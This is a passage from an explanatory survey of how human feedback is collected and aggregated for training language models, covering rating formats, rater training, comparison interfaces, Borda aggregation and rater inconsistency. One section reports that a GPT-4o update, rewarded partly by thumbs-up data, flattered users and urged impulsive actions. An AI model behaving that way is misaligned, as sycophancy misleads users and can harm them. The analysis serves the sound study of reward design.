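People also disagree when they all use the same method. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same scoring, ratings and comparisons agree 40.6 + 45/2 = 63.1% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because only the first sets one person against a majority, but they suggest that much of the apparent conflict between the methods is ordinary disagreement between people.

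Some of it seems to come from the format. In one example, people who compared two replies liked the denser one and found the other dull. People who scored the replies one at a time marked the denser one down for being dense and for straying from the instructions.

The feedback format also affected how well a system appeared to work. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using judgments from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few from people. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 replies from Alpaca-7B, and people judged the picks against replies from an older OpenAI model. When people made comparisons, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5. The difference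 under ratings is too small to mean much, but the comparison-trained model had a large advantage only when people judged in the format it was trained on.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer as a feedback model predicts, where a designer would usually look for a better model. They used the delivery game from earlier tests of two models, partial return and regret. Partial return counts only the rewards inside a clip, while regret counts the reward lost through the van's decisions.

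In the first experiment, 39 people saw the partial return displayed beside each clip, 43 saw the regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but in both groups that saw them, answers moved towards the displayed quantity. A real project couldn't do this, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the designer is trying to learn.

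The other experiments used methods that a real project could copy. Participants learned to calculate partial return or regret, practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs of clips. Some did all of this in the delivery game, while others learned the method there and then applied it in a new spaceship game with different rewards.

The simplest version changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to elicit preferences based on partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to elicit preferences based on regret.

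The table shows whether the answers fitted the target model better than the control group's did, and whether they led the learner to near-optimal driving more often.

| Change | Target | People (changed / control) | Did answers move towards the target? | Did learning improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
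| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
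| New question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| New question, random outcomes | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

The last two rows come from a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, so a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, which includes luck. The question instead moved answers significantly towards regret, so a designer can't assume that a reworded question will have the intended effect.

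Training people to use regret didn't carry over to the new game. People trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than those trained on partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired them out. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's answers already fitted regret fairly well. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic. Participants also took about twice as long when the study included training.

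These samples are small. The statistical tests treated up to 500 answers per group as separate observations, although only nine or ten people gave them, so the p-values probably overstate how certain the results are. The researchers also removed many participants for poor understanding or inattention, including 33 of the 60 in the first question experiment. In the same-game training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the people left in the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

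One objection is that this method teaches people to give answers that suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how a person turns their reward function into an answer, not the reward function itself. They add that even a perfect model of human choice might be too slow to learn from, which would be a reason to ask people to follow a simpler one.

Their experiments can't fully test this reply, because the researchers told participants what everything in the game was worth, so participants weren't expressing wants of their own. Outside a game, a rater who hears "immediate outcomes" all day might stop mentioning long-term problems that matter to them.

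The results also show that a closer fit to a model doesn't guarantee a better policy. When people learned to use partial return in the delivery game, their answers fitted the model better, but the policy trained on those answers drove worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. For example, when all clips are the same length, preferences based on partial return can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every move. A designer could test for harm by training one policy on the answers to each version of the question, then asking people who had seen neither version which policy they prefer.

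### Making comparisons easier

Comparing two long replies is difficult even when the question is clear. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a screen that uses GPT-4 to break each reply into short claims. The screen shows the claims most relevant to the user's request in darker text and draws lines between similar claims in the two replies. Raters can still read the original text and can hide the claims.

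In a test of DxHF, 160 people each made five comparisons with it and five with an ordinary screen. Accuracy, measured as agreement with the labels in an existing set of human preferences, rose from 61.6% with the ordinary screen to 66.3% with DxHF (p = 0.03), so DxHF mainly brought people's choices closer to those of earlier raters. Among the 138 people who were less than fully certain of some answers, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. The study used only ten pairs of replies, all of similar length and none requiring specialist knowledge.

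Shi and colleagues then removed one feature at a time in a study with 36 people. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full screen, 65.7% without the lines and 63% without the shading. These differences are small for a study of this size, though participants rated the full screen most useful.

Breaking text into claims also changes what the rater judges. In the running example, it would put the two endings side by side and make the mistake in summary B easy to notice. It would also break up the lively prose that makes a style-first rater prefer B. Shi and colleagues say the method doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence. They also acknowledge that the language model could introduce its own bias through the points it highlights, and one participant warned that raters might stop reading the text as a whole.

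*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface designed to get more information from each answer. It arranges video clips of a simulated robot in a circular chart, with similar clips close together. The user selects two groups of clips, moves or removes any that don't belong, and says which group is better. The system then turns this answer into several pairwise preferences.

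Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used this screen and an ordinary pairwise one, for 21 minutes each, to teach a one-legged robot to hop. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the group screen, and a smaller share of these were wrong (10.8% against 12.8%). Policies trained with the group screen earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the pairwise screen, and were better in seven of the ten cases, but the sample was too small to claim statistical significance. Participants found the group screen more useful but harder to use.

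An 86.7% gain in preferences provides less than 86.7% more evidence, because preferences from the same answer aren't independent. If a user compares a group of five clips with a group of eight, the system records eight preferences, and a careless answer can make all eight wrong. Even a careful answer can create false preferences. Suppose one group has clips worth 5 and 1, and the other has clips worth 3 and 2. The first group is better on average, but if the system pairs the clip worth 1 with the clip worth 3, it records a preference for the worse clip.

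The researchers tried recording all 40 possible pairs for groups of five and eight, but training often got stuck on mediocre policies.

In simulations by Kompatscher and colleagues, the final reward was 69% higher on average when a simulated user chose the groups than with pairwise comparisons. When every method was allowed the same number of preferences, this advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Groups that the system chose did worse than ordinary pairs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from collecting more preferences and from letting the user choose what to compare. However, the simulated user used the true rewards to help choose the groups, which a real user can't do as precisely.

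### When raters know they are training an AI

People may answer differently if they know that a system will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Some participants knew that their decisions would train an AI to play the game.

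These participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after hearing that their decisions no longer trained anything. WashU, the researchers' university, reports that the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants each.

This is a problem for a feedback model that treats the answers as ordinary behaviour. If a player rejects an offer of $2, the learner infers that fairness is worth more than $2 to this person, but the same person might have taken the money if no AI had been involved. The rejection can still be valid training data, because a designer who wants an AI to act as people think it should may prefer answers from people who know they are teaching. Predicting what people do would require answers from people who don't know this.

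The experiments don't show why people changed their behaviour. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the researchers didn't ask about motives. Kool said participants might simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

### What a thumbs-up can reward

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give a developer a lot of feedback from real users at little cost. But users choose which replies to rate, and Metz and colleagues point out that an optional rating may indicate an unusually strong reaction. Users also press the button before finding out whether the advice worked. A thumbs-up may therefore mean the reply was correct, or only that it was pleasant to read.

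In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It believed user feedback had probably made the problem worse, since such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

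Giving a useful signal more weight can make a flattering reply beat a frank one. Suppose the frank reply scores 1 on the developer's other measures and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-ups, while the flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.6. If the thumbs score has a weight of 0.5, the frank reply wins by 1.1 to 1.0. If the weight rises to 1, the flattering reply wins by 1.3 to 1.2, even though the replies and the users are the same.

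Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was likely to share the weakness of the feedback used in training. No test in the release process checked specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user data was positive. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the numbers look good.

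The total number of thumbs-ups also gives little information about which users liked a reply. OpenAI noted in its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit all of them.

### Design choices and warning signs

Each choice below limits the ones after it, so a designer should make them in this order and test them on a small group of raters first.

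| Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. What raters should judge, such as the result of a clip or the decisions in it | Another feedback model predicts the trial answers better than the intended one |
| 2. What the screen shows | Raters change their minds after reading the full story or the original text behind a list of claims |
| 3. How to word the question | Raters explain their answers by something the designer didn't mean to ask about |
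| 4. Which answers to allow | Ties are very common, most scores sit at one end of the scale, or ratings and comparisons disagree more than two groups of raters using the same format do |
| 5. What to tell raters about the purpose | People who know they are training an AI answer differently from people who don't |
| 6. How much to train raters | Many fail a comprehension test or lose concentration, or their answers fit the model better while the policy gets worse |
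| 7. How to turn answers into training data | The number of recorded preferences rises but the policy doesn't improve |
| 8. How to test the finished system | It improves only on the kind of question used in training, or experienced testers notice a problem that the scores don't show |

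## Interpreting disagreement and unstable answers

Suppose 100 raters compare two summaries, A and B, and 60 choose A. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry model estimates A's reward to be 0.41 higher than B's, regardless of why the other 40 chose B. They could have done so for at least four reasons, which call for different responses.

| Why raters disagree | Example | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
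| Random error | Some raters lost concentration and clicked the wrong button | Collect more answers |
| Different values | Some care more about style than accuracy | Decide how to combine the values, or serve the groups separately |
| Different readings of the question | Some take "better" to mean more accurate, others more enjoyable | Reword the question or split it |
| No settled view | Some have no opinion and click whatever stands out | Allow "no preference", or give these answers less weight |

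### Asking the same question twice

If each rater answers only once, a 60–40 split could mean that raters disagree with one another or that each rater's answer varies. Asking the same question twice helps separate these causes. If every rater independently chooses A with probability 0.6 each time, a rater gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If 60 raters firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, every rater repeats their first answer.

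In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot replies to their own questions, and ten of them returned three days later to judge 75 pairs again. They chose the same reply in 68% of cases. Ignoring ties, raters who pick the reply they prefer 80% of the time would produce this result, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with the same preferences and the same error rate would also agree only 68% of the time, so people who want the same thing can still disagree fairly often.

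Raters can also be consistent individually and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI replies were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their scores never moved by more than one point. But agreement between raters about similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, but the pattern suggests that raters were consistently applying different standards.

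Repeating a question doesn't show whether raters who consistently disagree have different values or read the question differently. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each will answer consistently, even though they are answering different questions. The researchers recommend interviewing raters and testing whether a question works differently in different groups.

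A designer can also ask raters about specific qualities separately from their overall preference. If raters agree on which summary is more accurate and which is more enjoyable but disagree on which they prefer, they probably weigh the two qualities differently. If they disagree even about accuracy, the cause is more likely to be what they know or how they understand the word "accurate".

### How one reward model combines different values

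A standard reward model gives each reply a single score, even if raters want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context includes who the rater is, what they need the reply for, which instructions they received and random mistakes.

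In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the advice for most users but seriously harms those who need the grant.

To write this down, let u(a, z) be the value of option a in context z. If raters make no errors, the share of votes for a over b is

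P(a over b) = average over z of [1 if u(a, z) > u(b, z), ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise]

Suppose a reading app tests three summaries of a story. Students preparing for an exam make up 60% of the raters, and the other 40% are people who plan to read the story.

| Summary | Value to students (60%) | Value to future readers (40%) | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the full plot | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
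| B: an outline without the ending | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| C: a vague teaser | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An option's *Borda score* is its average share of the votes against each of the other options. A wins 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, for a score of 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a score of 0.7. C wins 40% against A and 0% against B, for a score of 0.2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair is equally common in the data, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda scores. The model therefore ranks B first in this example, although most raters prefer A to B and A's average value is more than four times B's.

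The proof starts from the training loss. Setting its derivative with respect to a's score s(a) to zero gives

Σ σ(s(a) − s(c)) = Σ P(a over c)

where σ is the logistic function and both sums run over every other option c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually gets. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the option with the most actual wins must have the highest score. In the example, the fitted score for B is about 0.3 above A's and 1.5 above C's. The model predicts that A will win 42% of the votes against B and 78% against C. Both predictions are wrong, but they add up to the correct total of 1.2.

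The result depends on which pairs the study asks about and how often. If the app drops C, A wins by 60% to 40%. If it keeps C but compares A with B more than twice as often as it compares each of the other pairs, A also comes first. A designer who chooses pairs for convenience may therefore determine the winner without knowing it.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the students claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this weakness of Borda voting carries over to human feedback.

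Comparisons alone can't always identify the option with the highest average value. Suppose half of all users value a new feature at 3 and half at −1, and having no feature is worth 0. The feature's average value is 1, but it would be −1 if the two values were 1 and −3. Raters would split evenly in both cases. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every option. This assumption is plausible when the deviations are random slips, but not when one option is a grant that matters enormously to a few people.

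Borda scores give less weight to extreme values than an average does. This hurt the low-income students, but it can also protect a system from a small group with extreme preferences.

### Ways to handle different values

The simplest remedy is to record the context. If the app asks users why they want a summary, it can give A to students and B to future readers. The average value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, higher than the average for any single summary. But the designer has to know which context matters, and users have to be willing to reveal it.

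When the context is unknown, a *distributional reward model* can at least show that something is missing. It gives each reply a range of possible scores, and a wide range suggests that raters' reasons for judging the reply differ in ways not recorded in the model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions, one that learns an average and a spread, and one that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores.

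They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They removed the labels showing which criterion each rater had used. To measure the damage, they used *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

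| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| List of scores, combined data, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, combined data, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from scoring each reply near the bottom of its range, which penalises replies that are good by one standard and terrible by another. Learning a range didn't help by itself, since the model did worse than the standard one when judged by its average. The tests covered reward models from 2023, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot on them.

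Caution of this kind gives a lot of power to whoever dislikes a reply most. In the reading app, it would lead to choosing B, because B's worst value is 1 and A's is 0. A wide range also doesn't show what caused it, because careless answers can produce one as easily as differences in what raters value.

*Personal models* predict each rater's answers separately. *PluriHarms* (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, collecting 15,000 ratings. Personal traits such as education and experience of toxic behaviour helped explain who disagreed. Personalised methods predicted ratings significantly better, but still had much room for improvement. Personal models need many answers from each person, which raises the cost and the risk to privacy. They also don't show how to choose a policy that everyone must share, such as a rule about which requests to refuse.

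For shared decisions, a designer can openly choose a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a model predicting the vote on each pair can work with several rules, including Borda and majority voting, so the designer can change the rule without collecting new data.

| Rule | Winner in the app | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Borda score | B | The winner can change when an unpopular option joins or leaves |
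| Majority vote on each pair | A | It ignores how strongly people feel, and can produce a cycle with no winner |
| Highest average value | A | It needs ratings on a common scale, and people can exaggerate |
| Highest value for the worst-off group | B | It needs to know the groups and their values, and a very small group can decide |

No rule is neutral, and the standard method also uses one. Its designers just don't usually choose it.

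### When raters have no settled view

All these remedies assume that raters have preferences to combine, which survey researchers have long doubted. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine answers. They sort raters' responses into four types.

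| Type | What happens | Warning sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | Answers to the same question change over time | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Answers change with the wording | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the material or the task | Illogical answers, such as praise for a failed reply | Fix the task or screen raters |
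| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the rater's values or tastes | Answers stay steady over time and across wordings | Use for training |

Besides repeating and rewording questions, the researchers suggest reversing the order of the options and checking whether a rater takes a coherent position across related questions.

The researchers looked for these problems in two existing datasets. In PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases where someone gave identical replies to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

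These figures don't measure how common each type is, because the researchers classified only conflicting answers. They also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. They classified all 18 conflicts about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a reason to score such replies differently. A rater might have had one, such as having just seen a much better or worse reply.

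In the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, the researchers compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons. But the researchers considered only three of the seven prompt pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected one prompt to be rated higher, and 106 of the 240 differences matched that expectation.

The equivalent pairs give clearer evidence. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. One rater scored two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0. But one member of the research team decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably have noticed a difference.

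### What happens when a developer drops inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of the prompts, but their detailed results support a smaller figure of 11%. They drew panels of five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 of 150 labels, or 11%, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 labels. The reported figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 labels, or 18.7%, but a developer would apply only one of the two filters.

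They also found that the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. Since the two groups are about equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Their measure of inconsistency for this analysis is the spread of a person's ratings across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, divided by the spread across random prompts. It doesn't use repeated questions, so a rater who carefully separates dangerous requests about self-harm from requests for help looks less consistent than a strict rater who gives every prompt on that theme 100. Filtering by this measure might remove unreliable people, but it might also remove lenient people with good reasons. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

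The researchers found no easy way to screen raters in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent raters were.

### Does inconsistency mean there is no preference?

Random-utility models, such as Boltzmann choice, offer another explanation for unstable answers. They add random variation to the value of each option, so a person with a stable preference can still give different answers when two options are close in value. If a rater who chooses the better summary 60% of the time compares the same two summaries twice, these models predict the same answer both times only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who flips a coin.

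If this explanation is right, answers should be steadier when preferences are stronger. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favoured the same reply again in 74% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called it much better, and in 59% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. This fits the random-utility account, but with so few comparisons, chance could explain the gap.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a richer model of errors could fit inconsistent answers, but argue that the four types of response still need different treatment. They add that inconsistency in their data isn't symmetrical, because the less consistent raters were also more lenient. This second argument is weak, since it depends on the measure that can mistake careful distinctions for inconsistency. The first is stronger, because the right way to treat an unstable answer depends on what makes it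 change.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters have a settled view and prefer short summary A to long summary B by 40 to 20. The other 40 have no view. If they choose at random and split evenly, A wins by 60 to 40. The estimated reward difference falls from 0.69 to 0.41, but the order is still right. If they all pick the longer summary because it looks more thorough, B wins by 60 to 40 and the system learns to write long summaries. Collecting more answers would reduce the margin of error around this wrong estimate but would not correct it.

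Inconsistent answers alone don't show that a rater has no preference. When a rater does lack one, whatever influences the answers instead may matter more for training than the lack itself. A designer can look for these influences by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the replies or the wording of the question. If the answers shift in one direction, averaging won't remove the error. Consistent answers don't prove a genuine preference either, because a rater can be consistent by always picking the longer summary.

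To check whether raters answer consistently, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's questions, with at least 20 other questions in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank raters finely. With 20 repeats, a rater who gives the same answer 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%.

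### When many raters shift together

Tests of the pooled data can miss an error that raters share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its raters' answers into random halves and found that the overall preferences matched almost perfectly, with reliability scores of 0.966 and 0.975. This shows that the average is precise, but the halves would still have matched if stress or tiredness had affected the answers, because both halves would have been affected equally.

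In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for shifts of this kind. They suspect that raters who work for long periods under stress, or with disturbing material, come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Their evidence that raters work in such conditions comes mainly from content moderation. They have collected no data on whether the shift occurs, and the numbers in their paper are illustrative.

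If a fraction f of the answers come from raters in a shifted state, and the shift raises the probability of choosing a certain reply by δ, the overall probability of choosing that reply rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the estimated reward difference rises from 0 to 0.12. With a penalty strength λ of 0.1, as in the earlier example of standard training, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the favoured reply by about 3.3.

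Shared working conditions can also make the results look more certain than they are. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

The planned pilot would look for the emotional style in three publicly available versions of one language model. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, finding it wouldn't show that raters' stress was the cause. Showing that would require records of individual raters' work or a controlled experiment. A company with timestamps and rater identities could start by comparing answers to repeated questions before and after a batch of distressing material.

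### What role does the rater have?

Even when developers know why raters disagree, they still have to decide whose answer the system should follow. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on the rater's role, which developers rarely state. Raters might extend the designer's own judgment to cases the designer has no time to decide. They might provide evidence about a fact or about a community's views. Or they might have authority because of whom they represent, so that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

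| Role | Whom to recruit | What to do with dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designer | People likely to judge as the designer would | Treat it as error, and overrule it |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Treat it as a sign that someone may be wrong, and usually follow the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the percentages, because the split is what the study is measuring |
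| Authority | A random, representative group | Count it under a rule that is fair to those who lose |

A 60–40 split among raters can mean different things depending on the question. If the question is whether a medicine dose is correct, the 40% are probably mistaken, and a developer should look for better-qualified raters. If the question is whether a song lyric is offensive, the answer is that opinion is divided. Coyne thinks a company can follow its own taste on a chatbot's tone, but favours giving a representative group authority over politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance or refuse to answer.

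Authority is the hardest role to justify. Being paid by a company does not give a contractor the right to decide for the public. Coyne argues that a group of raters could acquire some authority if it is representative and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions, but notes that developers seldom agree to this explicitly. Majority rule is a natural starting point for such a group. It is easier to defend when people vote on many issues and have a chance of winning some than when the same minority always loses.

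Mixing raters' roles can defeat the purpose of a study. A developer who wants to learn a community's standards but removes raters who disagree with the company will learn mostly the company's standards. The same filter is sensible if raters are there to extend the designer's judgment, as in the work of Ouyang and colleagues, who screened raters partly by agreement with the researchers. High agreement between raters is a good sign when they are judging facts or applying the designer's rules, but not when they are supposed to represent a divided public.

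Vague instructions create the same confusion among raters. A rater asked to choose the more "harmless" reply may apply company policy, personal judgment or a guess about what most people think. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement between raters is often low, though the paper presents no experiment testing this. A company might also claim that raters had independent authority while controlling their answers, and so blame the public for decisions it effectively made itself.

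Coyne recommends collecting feedback on accuracy, style, offensiveness and other qualities separately, with raters and rules suited to each. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. Coyne leaves open whether that should be the designer, people with relevant knowledge or a representative group.

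## Breaking a written comment into its parts

People who write comments often judge accuracy, style and other qualities separately, as Coyne recommends, without being asked to. Suppose the story is about a woman who leaves her job, and summary A tells the plot in bullet points. The rater types below it, "Accurate, but it leaves out why she quit, and stop using bullet points."

| Part of the comment | Words | What the learner finds out | What it still has to work out |
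|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Accurate" | The facts in the summary are right | How much accuracy counts towards the whole |
| Place of the fault | "it leaves out why she quit" | Something is missing | Where the missing part belongs |
| Implied correction | The same words | The summary should give her reason | What the reason is, which only the story can supply |
| Standing instruction | "stop using bullet points" | The format is wrong | Which other texts the instruction covers |

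The rater never says how good the summary is overall. The word "but" suggests that the omission matters despite the accuracy, though it doesn't show how much.

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) separates feedback that supplies improved text, such as an edit or a rewrite, from feedback that only describes a quality or a desired change. This comment supplies no new text, so the system has to write the better summary itself and may get it wrong.

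### What a click or a score keeps

If the same rater compares summaries A and B and clicks A, the click records only that A is better. It can also mislead a reward model that adds up weights for features. A has bullet points and B doesn't, so the model will give the bullet points some of the credit for the win, although the rater wants them gone. Many more comparisons could correct this error, but the comment does so immediately.

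A score of 5 out of 7 records the overall strength of the judgment, which the comment leaves out, but it loses all four parts in the table. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of a comment they keep. Some train on the full critique, and others reduce it to a single number.

The 2026 survey also tested what each format adds, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people compared, scored and commented on the same pairs of replies. It used a simple classifier to predict which reply the majority preferred. One person's choice supplied most of the useful information, and that person's score and comment added little. But that person's own vote counted toward the majority, which gave the choice an advantage.

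Comments were much more informative about how strongly a person preferred one reply over another. They supplied 0.89 bits of information, compared with roughly zero when the researchers shuffled the comments between people. Some of that information may be trivial, since a person who writes "slightly better" is restating the score. According to the survey, comments also help explain why raters disagree, but its test of disagreement used the text of the replies without any comments.

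### What choice-based models leave out

The models covered so far have no place for six things that affect the meaning of a comment.

| What is missing from the model | How it arises in the comment |
|---|---|
| Which part of the output the rater means | The complaint about her reason concerns one event in the plot |
| How far a request extends | "Stop using bullet points" could cover this summary, all summaries or every reply |
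| Politeness and sarcasm | "Accurate" could be a courteous opening, or a joke about a summary that says almost nothing |
| Mistaken explanations | The summary may give her reason in a line the rater skipped |
| Dependence on earlier turns | "Stop" may refer to bullet points in previous summaries |
| The meaning of silence | The rater doesn't mention the stiff prose |

Jeon and colleagues' scheme can include sentences, but only if the designer specifies the behaviour each sentence stands for, called its grounding. Most of the table is about grounding.

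Raters can show which part of a text they mean by marking it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked the reasons. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per reply and only 0.5 liked ones. Leaving a passage unmarked doesn't imply a judgment of it, because the researchers hadn't asked annotators to label everything good or bad. Highlighting also works poorly for omissions. If a summary leaves out why someone quit, there is no passage to highlight.

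Models have had trouble for years telling when a request applies. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied requests such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." When they added a request to the prompt, the model also followed it where it didn't apply. To fix this, they had GPT-4 write some prompts that the request covered and others that only looked related. For example, if a user wants Python code without explanations, the request covers "Write a basic Queue class in Python" but not a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular. They trained the model to change its answers to the first kind of prompt and keep its old answers to everything else, which reduced overgeneralisation by 30%.

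Newer models still applied preferences where they didn't belong. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a user's stored preferences, such as a humorous tone, and asked them to write formal messages to people such as tax officials. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the unsuitable preferences, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. An instruction to use only suitable preferences cut these figures to 22% and 13%.

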